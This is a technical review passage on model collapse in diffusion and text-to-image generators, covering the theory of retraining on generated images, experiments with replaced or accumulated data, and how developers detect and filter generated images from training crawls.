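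Suppose the distribution of an image property has two peaks, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that $t_0$ is 0.1. The peaks merge after 15 passes. With 10 per cent fresh data, about a fifth of the limiting distribution ($0.9^{15}$) has passed through the model more than 15 times, and the two peaks have merged in that part. With 50 per cent fresh data, that part is only about 0.003 per cent of the distribution.

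Fine structure fades faster than coarse structure. Khelifa and colleagues describe the distribution by its departures from pure noise and give each departure a degree $k$. The mean has degree one and the spread degree two, while high degrees describe details such as tails and multiple peaks. The share that survives in the limit is

$$m_k=\frac{a\,r_k}{1-(1-a)\,r_k},\qquad r_k=e^{-kt_0/2}$$

With $a=0.1$ and $t_0=0.1$, 49 per cent of a degree-two departure remains, but only 13 per cent of a degree-ten departure does. Raising $a$ to 0.5 with the same $t_0$ increases these figures to 83 and 44 per cent.

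The theorem assumes that the real distribution has a finite variance and a smooth density that is positive everywhere. Real images don't strictly meet the last condition because pixel values have a limited range. The result extends to imperfect learning. If the other errors stay below some level in every round, the loop remains within a fixed distance of the ideal limit, and a persistent error in any one departure grows by a factor of at most $1/a$, the same factor as in the simple recursion.

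As a remedy, Khelifa and colleagues propose stopping the sampler at a lower noise level in each successive round. If the level falls to zero, the ideal loop returns to the real distribution. With a real network, instability near zero limits how quickly a developer can lower the level.

A test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, suggests that errors other than stopping early matter more in practice. Over eight rounds, the generated images lost fine detail, and the loss was fastest when there was little fresh data. Stopping early would have added fine variation between pixels, because it leaves some noise in the image. Khelifa and colleagues attribute the loss to smoothing by the learned model, one of the errors their ideal case leaves out.

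### The first loops with images

Researchers observed the damage before anyone proved these theorems. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first released in 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues tested three kinds of loop. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trained only on images made by earlier models. The synthetic augmentation loop added generated images to a fixed set of real ones. The fresh data loop added new real images every round.

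Without enough fresh data, the images lost quality or variety, depending on whether sampling was biased towards typical, clean-looking images. Biased sampling kept quality high for longer but made variety fall faster. In the example with handwritten digits, guidance also made the images clearer but less varied.

According to Shi and colleagues, Alemohammad's group argued that keeping the original real images only delays the decline. Later researchers disputed this, and much of the disagreement is about what happens to old data.

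### Replacing or accumulating old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of building the training set without adding new real data. One replaces the old data, so each new model learns only from the previous model's output. The other accumulates data, so each new model learns from the original real data and everything generated since.

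For small language models trained on children's stories, errors on test data rose with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Diffusion models that generate the shapes of molecules gave a similar result over eight rounds. With replacement, most of the damage occurred in the first round of training on generated data. This would be expected from imperfect fitting, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

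The results for images were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders as image generators on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 face images. When generated images replaced the earlier training data, the faces eventually all looked alike. When generated images were added to the earlier data, the error still rose, but much more slowly. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared.

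Later models in the accumulating loop also had more training data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control with language models. Each time, they replaced the old data with a generated set as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so size alone doesn't explain the benefit of accumulation.

For a sequence of linear regressions, they could calculate how the average squared error grows. If one round of random error counts as 1, the contributions add up as follows:

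| Training data | Contribution of round $i$ | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replaced, same amount each round | $1$ | 100 |
| Replaced, growing amount | $1/i$ | 5.2 |
| Accumulated | $1/i^2$ | 1.6 |

In round $i$, the new batch makes up about $1/i$ of the accumulated data. A random error in that batch therefore shifts the result by about $1/i$ of the error's size and adds about $1/i^2$ of its squared size to the squared error. Summed over all rounds, the $1/i^2$ terms never exceed $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. If each round instead replaces the data with a larger set, the total keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

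Kazdan and colleagues found much the same for the Gaussian. With accumulation, the expected variance falls by a factor of $1-1/(nt^2)$ in round $t$. Over infinitely many rounds, the share that remains is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{nt^2}\right)=\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

For $n=100$, the remaining variance is 98.4 per cent of the original, compared with 37 per cent after only 100 rounds of replacement. It stays high even though real data makes up just 1 per cent of the pool once the pool holds 100 batches.

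Accumulation works less well against an error that every model repeats. With replacement, the output of the 100th model has passed through 100 models. With accumulation, it has passed through an average of

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{100}\approx5.2$$

Kazdan and colleagues study kernel density estimation, which places a small blur around every data point. They prove that if the width of the blur stays fixed, the error grows without limit even when data accumulates, though very slowly. If the blur narrows quickly enough as the data grows, the spread stays finite. A repeated error, such as the smoothing typical of variational autoencoders, might also explain why the generated faces kept getting worse.

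Accumulation also has a practical drawback, because each training run is larger than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a setup in which all the data stays in a pool but each model learns from a random sample of constant size. They tried it on five tasks, none involving images, which were Gaussian modelling, kernel density estimation, linear regression, and two ways of training language models. In all five, the error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

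### From new images to copies

Shi and colleagues tested both replacement and the fixed budget on images. Their diffusion models changed from producing new images to copying their training images. In the main experiments, they started with 1,024 to 32,768 real CIFAR-10 photographs, then trained each new model from scratch using only images from the previous one.

To detect copying, they measured the distance $d$ from each generated image $x$ in the set $G$ to the nearest image $z$ in that round's training set $T$, and took the average:

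$$\mathrm{GS}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\min_{z\in T}d(x,z)$$

A low generalisation score means that the model mostly copies its training images. With 1,024 training images, the model copied from the first round onward. With 32,768, it generated new images at first but lost this ability over several rounds, as the score fell almost exponentially. After the first round, the training images were generated, so later models were copying the output of earlier ones.

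The overall variance of the images fell only slightly. The pictures still covered much the same range, but they formed many tight clusters within it. Suppose 1,000 pictures of a market are spread evenly between day and night, and 1,000 others are 50 near-copies of each of 20 scenes. The two sets can have the same variance, but a model can memorise the second far more easily.

Shi and colleagues measured this clustering by the entropy of the training set, which they estimated from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour. Entropy fell from round to round, and its correlation with the logarithm of the generalisation score was 0.91. Some correlation is expected, since both measures use nearest-neighbour distances and both fell over time. A better test is to raise the entropy and see whether the models improve.

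One remedy is to choose training images that are far apart. Greedy selection starts with a random image, then repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from its nearest neighbour among the images already chosen. A gentler version accepts any image beyond a certain distance from those already chosen, and lowers that distance until the set is full. Both measure distance using embeddings from DINOv2, an image-recognition network, so the distance reflects differences in content more than in pixels.

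With a fixed budget, greedy selection lowered the FID in the eighth round from 75.7 to 44.7. But it also increased the share of real images in the training data. On FFHQ, a collection of faces, 65 per cent of the images selected in the eighth round were real, compared with 12.5 per cent in a random sample. Greedy selection favours isolated images, and the real images were less tightly clustered than the generated ones. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra real images.

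The replacement experiments are more informative on this point because the later training sets contained no real images. Each model generated twice as many images as the next one needed, and the selection kept half of them. This still slowed the rise in FID and worked better than training on all the images. In a comparison of different cut-offs, removing near-copies helped until too few images were left. The FID was 49.5 when the next model used every image, 38.2 when it used 80 per cent and 56.0 when it used 20 per cent.

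A single round with fresh data gave a smaller gain. A model trained on 32,768 real photographs had an FID of 28.0. Shi and colleagues then pooled those photographs with 10,000 generated images and 10,000 fresh photographs. A model trained on 40,000 random images from the pool did worse, with an FID of 30.8. That sample would have contained about 32,400 real images, almost as many as the original training set, so the generated images probably made the model worse. A model trained on 40,000 selected images from the pool had an FID of 27.5, slightly better than the original model.

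These experiments used small models and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. With a fixed budget, the generalisation score also fell, but the loop ran for fewer than ten rounds, so it isn't clear whether the score would have levelled off.

### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. *Context Collapse* (2026) separates early collapse (the loss of rare cases) from late collapse (the loss of most variety), following Shumailov and others, who introduced the term. Kazdan and colleagues reserve the term for models that become useless. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theoretical work, use it to mean an error that grows without limit.

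Whether the faces that lost their glasses count as model collapse depends on the definition. They fit the description of early collapse because they had lost rare details. But they were not useless, and about eight rounds of training are too few to show whether the error has a limit.

Other researchers define collapse by what happens when a developer adds more data. *Context Collapse* describes a result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1 per cent of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the finding that accumulation keeps errors bounded. Suppose a model's error is $1/n+0.01$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and the 0.01 comes from generated data. The error never exceeds 1.01, but beyond a few thousand examples, more data barely reduces it.

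Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues surveyed the competing definitions of model collapse in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). According to Shi and colleagues, both that survey and *Collapse or Thrive?* treat the loss of variance as too slow to matter much in practice. Shi and colleagues agree about variance but point out that visible quality and variety can decline within a few rounds of training.

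### Which loop resembles the web

Old photographs stay on the web when a new generator comes out, so full replacement is a poor model of how training data develops. Kazdan and colleagues think the most realistic scenario is that generated data from many models accumulates while new real data keeps arriving. They conclude that collapse is unlikely, especially since developers also filter their data, a step the experiments left out.

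Their argument is strongest for subjects with plenty of old photographs. It is weaker for a new building or fashion, because all the data on it is recent and a large share may be generated. A collection of mostly real images can therefore still contain few real examples of a particular subject.

In a test on Gemma 2, a language model from Google, Kazdan and colleagues found that the amount of real data and its share of the training set both matter. They trained the model for one round on different mixtures of real and generated answers. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 generated ones improved the results. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always made the results worse, even though all the real data was kept. In that range, a purely real set could even beat a mixed set with ten times as many real examples. These findings may not apply to image generators.

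## Experiments that retrain text-to-image models on their own images

An image model that takes no text learns a single distribution of pictures. A text-to-image generator learns a different one for each prompt and stores them all in the same weights. If $\pi(c)$ is the share of training images with caption $c$, training reduces

$$L(\theta)=\sum_c\pi(c)\,\mathbb E\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

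In a retraining loop, the captions are usually the prompts that produced the images, so the choice of prompts determines what each round reinforces. Suppose a developer retrains a model on 1,000 of its own pictures of markets and none of lighthouses. Anything the market pictures have in common, such as garish umbrellas, becomes more common in the next model's images. Retraining can also change how the model draws lighthouses, because it uses some of the same weights to draw wet stone in both scenes. Without lighthouse pictures in the training set, training doesn't correct those changes.

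A fixed list of prompts also offers some protection. If one prompt asks for a flooded night market in every round, that subject can't drop out of the training set by chance. Pictures of it can still become more alike, especially if each round includes only a few.

Gao and Li (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, analyse this retraining with a simple model that has a separate Gaussian for the images of each text. They refit each Gaussian every round to new images drawn from it. In one dimension, the Gaussian for a text with 50 images per round keeps an average of 95 per cent of its standard deviation after ten rounds, and the Gaussian for a text with five images per round keeps 54 per cent. If the model that chooses the texts is retrained too, it concentrates on fewer texts, so images for the rare ones become alike even sooner. Because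 each text has its own Gaussian, the analysis doesn't cover damage that spreads from one text to another, which can happen in a neural network.

### Nine hundred faces

In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on faces. They selected 900 photographs from FFHQ, 30 for each of 30 combinations of age, race and gender. The generator heavily altered each photograph, rather than starting from pure noise, using a prompt of the form "a photo of a [age] [race] [gender]". They then trained the generator on the resulting images for 50 passes, used it to produce 900 new ones from the same prompts, and repeated this for five rounds. They trained only the U-Net, the network that removes the noise, and left the text encoder and the VAE unchanged.

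They ran the loop with six different shares of generated images, from none to 100 per cent. The smallest share above zero was 3.3 per cent, or one generated face and 29 real ones for each demographic group. Quality improved slightly in the first round, but by the fifth the faces were highly distorted in every run that included generated images. When generated images made up more than 10 per cent of the training set, the faces also looked very similar to one another. The run with only real photographs showed no such damage, so repeated training on a small set of faces doesn't explain the damage in the other runs.

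Bohacek and Farid did two further runs to test whether obvious flaws in the generated images caused the collapse. In one, they matched the colours of each generated image to those of a real photograph. In the other, they replaced low-quality faces before each round. The models collapsed as quickly as in the other runs, which suggests that the harmful differences are hard to see or that removing the worst images leaves too many smaller flaws.

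The distortion also appeared in images made from prompts that were not used in the retraining. Bohacek and Farid asked for scenes such as a marine biologist diving amid sunflowers and a football team grilling at a snowy ski resort. The model retrained with 25 per cent generated faces often gave these scenes the same textured blemishes as its portraits. The evidence is a set of example pictures for five prompts, without scores, and all five include people. Pictures of subjects without people, such as teapots or empty landscapes, would better show how far the damage spreads.

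To see whether the damage was reversible, Bohacek and Farid trained the 25 per cent model for another five rounds on real photographs alone. Some faces improved, but others kept their blemishes. The FID returned to its original level. They write that the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, "almost recovers", but the average they give is 27.3, well below the original model's 35.1. The scores also varied more from image to image, with a standard deviation of 4.2 instead of 2.8.

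### Guidance and small shares of generated images

Under the simple recursion for fresh data, training on 96.7 per cent real images would keep the error within 4 per cent of what a single round adds, so collapse at that proportion is hard to explain. One possible reason is that the recursion assumes old errors reach the next model only through its training images. Bohacek and Farid's loop appears to start each round from the previous round's weights, which would carry old errors too. The incomplete recovery on real photographs fits this explanation.

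Carrying weights over from one round to the next can't be the only reason for the deterioration, because images also deteriorated in a loop that restarted from the original weights every time. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four small collections of Pokémon, celebrity faces, butterflies and drawings. In each round, they adapted the original generator to the latest images with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then used the new model to generate one image for each prompt. The images began to deteriorate in the third round and became unrecognisable two or three rounds later.

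Replacing 90 per cent of the generated images with real ones slowed the decline, but the FID still doubled in six rounds. Yoon and colleagues report that collapse started with as little as 5 per cent generated images for the Pokémon and 2 per cent for the celebrities, although their figure captions give 10 and 5 per cent. Keeping all earlier images in the training set didn't prevent collapse either, whereas it greatly slowed the damage in the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

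The guidance scale affected the speed of the decline more than any other setting tested. At a scale of 7.5, colours became too strong and patterns repeated, while at 1.0 the images blurred until they had no structure. The best values were 2.5 for the Pokémon and drawings and 1.5 for the photographs.

Guidance exaggerates the difference between the prediction with a prompt and the one without. Yoon and colleagues' standard training always included the caption, so flaws in the training images mainly affected the prediction with a prompt. At a scale of 7.5, the gap between the two predictions grew from round to round. If guidance multiplies an inherited flaw by $g$, the recursion with a share $a$ of fresh data becomes

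$$e_{t+1}=g(1-a)\,e_t+c$$

With 90 per cent real images, the error levels off at $1.11c$ when $g=1$ and at $1.43c$ when $g=3$. Because FID is built from squared distances, an error of $1.43c$ would give roughly twice the FID of an error of $c$. Without real images, $g=3$ would triple any earlier error in every round. The value of 3 is only an illustration, but even a few generated images could do lasting damage when each round amplifies their flaws.

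Yoon and colleagues' remedy, ReDiFine, acts on both parts of this process. It omits the caption 20 per cent of the time during training and lowers the guidance scale as each image forms. With a starting scale of 7.5, it did about as well as the best constant scale for each collection. In a longer test, its images kept their quality for 12 rounds, unlike those made at a constant scale of 2.5.

### Ten rounds with Stable Diffusion and BLIP-2

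Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, studied an image generator and a captioning model together. They started with 1,000 images and human-written captions from MS-COCO. In the plain loop, they used Stable Diffusion to generate new images from the captions, then trained it on the resulting pairs. They repeated this for ten rounds, updating all the generator's weights and adding no fresh data.

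Further experiments changed where the captions or the images came from. In relabelling, the vision-language model BLIP-2 wrote a new caption for each generated image, with its weights kept fixed. In joint retraining, BLIP-2 was also trained on the generated image-caption pairs before it wrote the captions. In other runs, a second generator with fixed weights supplied some of the images.

| Training data | FID at round ten |
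|---|---:|
| Plain loop | 253.2 |
| Images from the original generator in every round | 242.1 |
| Images made at two guidance scales | 241.3 |
| Relabelling by a fixed BLIP-2 | 223.1 |
| Joint retraining with BLIP-2 | 312.5 |
| Images from another version of Stable Diffusion mixed in | 207.3 |
| Images from Flux.1 mixed in | 194.2 |

These values can't be compared with FIDs from other papers, because Hu and colleagues evaluated groups of only 200 images, and small samples inflate the FID. The uncertainties they give for most rows, about 5 to 8 points, seem to describe variation between groups of test images. They don't measure how much the result would change if the whole loop ran again.

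Judged by FID, most of the damage came from ten rounds of training on generated images, and little came from the usual explanation, errors building up from one round's images to the next. In the second row's run, the training images always came from the original generator, so errors couldn't build up this way, but the FID was still only 11 points better than the plain loop's.

The gains from mixing in other images are also hard to explain. Adding images from Flux.1 gained 59 points. Flux.1 is a newer generator with a different design, so its images may correct some of Stable Diffusion's flaws. But adding images from another version of Stable Diffusion, which should share many of those flaws, still gained 46 points. Having a fixed source of images can't explain that gain either, because the run that used only images from the original generator barely improved on the plain loop. Repeated runs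 would show how much of these differences is due to chance.

Hu and colleagues say in the text that their main model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they list version 1.4 in their results tables and settings. The two versions are similar, so the discrepancy matters little for the plain loop. In the mixed run, however, it is unclear which version they retrained and which they kept fixed.

### Relabelling and joint retraining

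Relabelling can preserve what a generator has learned about words even when its images don't match their prompts. Suppose the generator receives the prompt "a fish stall in the rain" and draws a stall with lanterns but no fish. Training on that pair weakens the link between the word "fish" and images of fish. If BLIP-2 relabels the picture "a stall with lanterns", the new pair is accurate and doesn't weaken that link. But if the new caption becomes the prompt for the next image, that prompt no longer mentions fish, and the loop can lose subjects as a description loop does.

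Hu and colleagues offer a related explanation. They argue that the generator already links the original captions to real images, so training it to link them to generated images creates a conflict, which new captions avoid. To test this, they added a short tag to the start of the original captions. The tag "Synthetic image of" lowered the FID from 253.2 to 244.5, "#" lowered it to 245.2, and "A bright image of" to 238.9, so the tag's meaning seems to matter little. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty, and relabelling lowered the FID much more.

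Retraining BLIP-2 and Stable Diffusion together gave the worst images and the worst captions. BLEU-4 measures how many sequences of up to four words in a caption match human captions. BLIP-2's captions scored 0.017 after it was trained on its own captions alone, 0.032 when a fixed Stable Diffusion generated new images for those captions, and 0.009 when both models were retrained. All three scores are close to zero, and the uncertainties of the first two overlap, so the captions add little to the evidence from the images.

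This result is in the same direction as Gao and Li's theory, in which retraining the text and image models together speeds up the loss of variety. A captioning model retrained on damaged images can learn to leave the damage out of its captions, as if it were normal. For example, if the pictures of stalls all turn orange, a fixed BLIP-2 may write "an orange stall", while a retrained one may write only "a stall". The next image generator, trained on the shorter caption, then learns to produce orange stalls from the prompt "a stall".

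### Why CLIPScore rose and variety fell

In the plain loop, the images matched their captions better with each round, according to CLIPScore, but became less varied. The variance of their CLIP embeddings dropped four times as fast as in a comparison run trained on real images. Hu and colleagues observed that objects and fine details not mentioned in the captions disappeared, especially from backgrounds.

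This can raise CLIPScore directly. Treat an image's embedding as the sum of a part of length $a$ that points the same way as the caption and a part of length $b$, at right angles to it, for everything else in the picture. The cosine similarity is then

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=3$, the result is 0.32. If half the unmentioned content disappears, $b$ falls to 1.5 and the result rises to 0.55, even though the image shows the requested market no better than before. The unmentioned content also makes one picture of a market different from another, so losing it reduces variety.

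Hu and colleagues also found that the average image embedding moved further from the average caption embedding. This seems to contradict the higher CLIPScore, but for embeddings of length one,

$$2-2\,\mathbb E[\cos(u,v)]=\lVert\mu_v-\mu_u\rVert^2+\mathrm{Var}(v-u)$$

where $\mu_v$ and $\mu_u$ are the average image and caption embeddings, and the last term is the total variance of the difference between an image and its caption. In an invented example, the average cosine rises from 0.30 to 0.32, so the left-hand side falls from 1.40 to 1.36. The squared distance between the averages can still rise from 0.70 to 0.80 if the variance falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Images that become more alike can thus move away from the captions as a group while each matches its own caption better.

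A rising CLIPScore therefore doesn't prove that a retraining loop is healthy, and the score can also fall as a model collapses. The distorted faces in Bohacek and Farid's experiment matched their prompts less well, and Yoon and colleagues also found lower scores for their damaged images. The direction of the change may depend on whether the loop mainly removes details or distorts the requested subject.

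### Why captions became more varied

When BLIP-2 was trained on its own captions, the variance of its captions increased. After ten rounds, it used about 100 more distinct tokens on the test images than a version trained repeatedly on captions from the original BLIP-2, and about 200 more than one trained on human captions. The captions contained more details but also more grammatical errors.

Unlike the image loop, the captioning loop keeps the same real images throughout. Hu and colleagues argue that images contain more variety than captions, and that training to connect the two raises the variety of the captions towards that of the images. In the image loop, the fixed captions reduce the variety of the images.

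The captions' greater variance was partly noise. The model's probabilities for the next word became more spread out, so it produced unusual words more often, and some of those words were wrong. A measure of variety alone would therefore count mistakes along with new descriptions. The captions matched the images best in the third round, according to CLIPScore. CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive words shared with human captions, rose until the fifth round and then fell. BLEU-4, which is more sensitive to fluent wording, fell faster than in the comparison runs.

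### Colour and apparent gender

The colours in the generated images also became more saturated. This happened even in the run with real images, but more so in the plain loop. Hu and colleagues also generated images of people in ten occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender, and had a classifier label 100 images for each occupation as male or female. After ten rounds, the share labelled female had generally risen, even for occupations where most people already looked female.

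The training captions had no gendered words, and a drift that only exaggerated existing majorities would have pushed some occupations towards men. Hu and colleagues suspected that the generator links strong colours with women, so they reran the loop, reducing the saturation of the generated images after every round. For most occupations, the gender balance moved back towards that of the original generator.

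Because the saturation was changed deliberately, this is stronger evidence than the two trends alone. But the classifier may be more likely to label a person female when the colours are strong. Running it on the same portraits at several levels of saturation would show how much of the shift comes from the classifier and how much from changes in the people drawn. The occupation prompts also differed from the training captions, so the shift is a second example, this time quantified, of retraining changing how a model responds to other prompts.

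Colour drift doesn't explain collapse as a whole, since Bohacek and Farid's faces deteriorated even when their colours matched real photographs.

### Larger generators and larger training sets

Most of these loops used about a thousand images per round or fewer. Yoon and colleagues also tried sets of a few thousand, for instance by using 2,000 celebrity faces, merging their four collections or drawing five images per prompt. With more faces, collapse began later but was still severe by the sixth round. Drawing five images per prompt delayed it by about one round, and merging the collections didn't prevent it at low or high guidance scales. Developers train commercial generators on hundreds of millions of images, so small flaws in a few images would have much less influence than in a set of 900 faces that the model trains on 50 times per round.

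Bohacek and Farid cite an earlier experiment with larger collections, by Hataya, Bao and Arai (2023). *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* reports that Hataya and colleagues replaced different shares of the images in ImageNet and MS-COCO with generated ones, and found a relatively small effect on image quality but less variety. Their setup is closer to a web collection that already contains some generated images, and their results suggest that the rapid destruction of faces is not typical of large training sets.

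The retrained generators are also old. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 all date from 2022 and have around a billion weights. Yoon and colleagues saw similar damage in the larger Stable Diffusion XL, but they used training settings chosen for version 1.5, which may have made the damage worse. Hu and colleagues used Flux.1 only to generate images and did not retrain it. No known study has run a comparable test on a generator the size of Qwen-Image.

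Newer work studies several models that train on one another's output, as they might on the web. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent the models as a network whose links show how much generated data passes between them. Their theory predicts that this exchange makes the models more alike. If Flux.1 were also retrained on Stable Diffusion's images, it might therefore gradually lose the differences that seem to have made its images useful. Wei and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, not on text-to-image generators.

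### When language models write the prompts

Most of the text in Yoon and colleagues' retraining loop was machine-written. The captioning model BLIP generated descriptions for most of the images, and a second program added tags such as "masterpiece" and "simple background" for the Pokémon. The same texts served as prompts in every round. With shorter prompts, the Pokémon pictures had fewer repeated patterns but also less variety. Prompt length hardly changed the amount of damage to the celebrity faces, though very short and very long prompts moved the images further from the originals. Yoon and colleagues did not compare machine-written prompts with human-written ones in any of these runs.

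Language models have also written prompts from scratch for training images, with good results over one or a few rounds. *SELMA* (Li, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 1,000 prompts for each of five skills, such as counting objects or following long descriptions, starting from three examples each time. A program discarded prompts that were too similar to earlier ones. The generator made one image per prompt, and the team trained it on these images without filtering them. They trained separate LoRA weights for each skill and averaged the five sets.

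After this single round, scores rose by up to 2.1 per cent on TIFA and 6.9 per cent on DSG, a similar question-based benchmark. The DSG gain may be overstated, because the team used that benchmark to choose the best stage of training and modelled its prompts on five of the collections DSG draws from. Stable Diffusion XL also improved when it trained on images from the weaker Stable Diffusion 2, so the benefit didn't depend on images from a stronger model.

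*DreamSync* (2023) describes a three-round training loop in which Google's language model PaLM 2 wrote 28,250 prompts and a set of questions about each. The generator produced eight images per prompt, and two vision-language models scored them, one by answering the questions and the other by rating their appearance. For each prompt, only the best-looking image that passed both tests entered the training set. In the first round, just over a quarter of the prompts had an image that passed, and the share rose in later rounds.

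After three rounds, Stable Diffusion XL's TIFA score rose from 83.5 to 85.2 and its score for appearance from 60.9 to 64.3. The older Stable Diffusion 1.4 improved less, from 76.6 to 77.6 on TIFA and from 44.6 to 44.9 for appearance. The team stopped there because further rounds brought little gain. It didn't report a run with unfiltered images, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

These gains are consistent with the experiments that ended in collapse. The faces in Bohacek and Farid's experiment also improved in the first round, and Hu and colleagues' images matched their captions better while losing variety. Question-based scores rise when images match their prompts better, even if variety falls, because they cover only what the prompt mentions. Neither *SELMA* nor *DreamSync* relied on a measure of how much images for the same prompt vary, so their models could have lost some variety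 without affecting the main scores.

The text stored with each image also determines where a language model's habits end up. Suppose 30 per cent of the real pictures of rainy markets show dusk, but a prompt rewriter adds dusk to nine prompts out of ten. A developer then trains on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, all with the caption "a market in the rain". The share showing dusk is

$$0.5\times0.30+0.5\times0.90=0.60$$

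so the next generator learns to draw dusk twice as often, even when no rewriter is present. If the generated pictures keep their full rewritten prompts as captions, the word "dusk" accounts for the dark sky, and the short prompt should change much less. Testing this would require the same generator and subjects in four loops, with human or machine-written prompts and with short or full captions.

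## Filtering, labelling and deliberately using generated images in training

Researchers who run a retraining loop know how many generated images each training set contains, but a developer who crawls the web has to estimate that number. The developer then decides which images to remove, which to keep under a label and which to add deliberately.

### How many images on the web are generated

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the broadest measurement, covers text and analyses more than five million web pages from 2019 to 2026. It estimates that hardly any pages contained AI-generated text before 2022, but almost a quarter did by August 2026. The share is lower on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites, and highest on pages at the edges of the web's link network. A crawl that favours well-connected pages should therefore collect less AI-generated text.

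For images, the available measurements cover particular platforms and topics. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that 12.33 per cent of the images in election posts on X were generated, about ten times the share for the posts' text. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that generated images made up about 25 per cent of top search results on TikTok and 4.9 per cent on Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. Neither figure can represent the whole web, since the share differed fivefold between two platforms in the same countries. A training crawl also takes in shop catalogues, archives and old photographs, where generated images are probably less common than in TikTok search results.

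A raw count from a detector also needs correcting. If the true share is $q$, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the generated images and a share $f$ of the real ones, the share it flags overall is

$$o=qr+(1-q)f,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{o-f}{r-f}$$

With $r=0.90$ and $f=0.05$, a raw count of 12.33 per cent would mean a true share of 8.6 per cent. The same detector would flag 5 per cent of a collection with no generated images. The web-text study makes a similar correction using several detectors, and its estimate includes the uncertainty about their error rates.

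### Removing sources

Filtering removes most crawled images before a generator is trained. *WeLM-Image* (2026) reports filtering about five billion images from internal collections, the internet, and public and licensed datasets down to 0.6 billion. The filters checked resolution, blur, duplicates and safety. A separate model, trained on comparisons between pairs of images, scored each image for attractiveness and usefulness in training. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also filter by appearance and technical quality.

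Filters for appearance can make the problem worse, because many generated images are clean, well lit and neatly composed. If 10 per cent of a crawl is generated, and generated images pass such a filter twice as often as real ones, the share afterwards is

$$\frac{2\times0.10}{2\times0.10+0.90}\approx0.18$$

One way to lower the share of generated images in training data is to drop whole websites or collections that contain a high proportion of them. Tencent does this for its generator, and also runs a detector on individual images, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025).

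Dropping whole sources works best when a few of them hold most of the generated images. *Synthetic Politics* found this pattern on X, where 10 per cent of image sharers contributed 80 per cent of the generated images. If the worst tenth of a crawl's sources held 80 per cent of its generated images and 10 per cent of its real ones, dropping them would cut the generated share from 10 to 2.4 per cent. The developer would still need a detector, or people checking samples, to find those sources. Dropping them might also remove real images of a particular kind, such as digital art, because a site for digital artists is likely to have many real and generated images.

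### What developers say generated images do

By 2024, Google was removing generated images from its training data because the model might otherwise learn the artifacts and biases common in them (*Imagen 3*, 2024). Tencent's report argues that generated images distort the natural distribution of the data and make it harder for training to converge on a good solution. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) warns that hidden artifacts in generated images limit how good the generator's own images can become.

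Several teams describe the same visual flaw, overly smooth surfaces. *Wan-Image* (2026) scores each training image on more than 20 qualities, including signs of AI generation and over-smoothing (for example, "greasy textures"). People then inspect random samples to check the automatic scores. *LPM* (2025), a report on a video-restoration system from the Chinese platform Kuaishou, notes that many generated images are too smooth and have too little random fine detail. A restoration model has to supply that detail, so the team removes generated images from its data.

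According to Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, even a small fraction of generated images in the training data gives a model's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. Training may progress faster at first, but the model settles too early on a narrow solution, and later fine-tuning can't make its images as realistic. The LongCat team, which trained on 1.2 billion samples, built its own detector to remove generated images.

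A developer could test whether generated images harm training by training the same generator twice, with and without a known share of them. The LongCat team attributes its claim of harm to its own experiments, but gives no share, score or comparison. The statements from Google and Tencent are just as brief, and the Kuaishou team says only that the harm may happen. The teams' agreement is some evidence, since they all have large image collections and a commercial interest in filtering them well, but they may have copied the precaution from one another.

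The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) includes an ablation (a comparison with one component changed) in which the team trained an early version of its generator with and without an additional set of filters. After 1.6 million training steps, the filtered version did worse on GenEval, on another benchmark called OneIG and on a measure similar to FID, while its score on DPG-Bench hardly changed. The measure similar to FID was worse at all 32 points at which the team compared the two versions. The filters combined several criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing generated images, but it does show that the coverage lost through filtering can outweigh the gain in quality.

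The LongCat team writes in its introduction that it excludes all generated images until fine-tuning, but a later section describes an exception for rare subjects and styles. The team trains small sets of added weights on a few examples of each, uses them to generate more images, and includes these at a low rate in the middle stage of training. For fine-tuning, it uses several hundred thousand images in all, a mix of real pictures and generated ones that experts have checked by hand.

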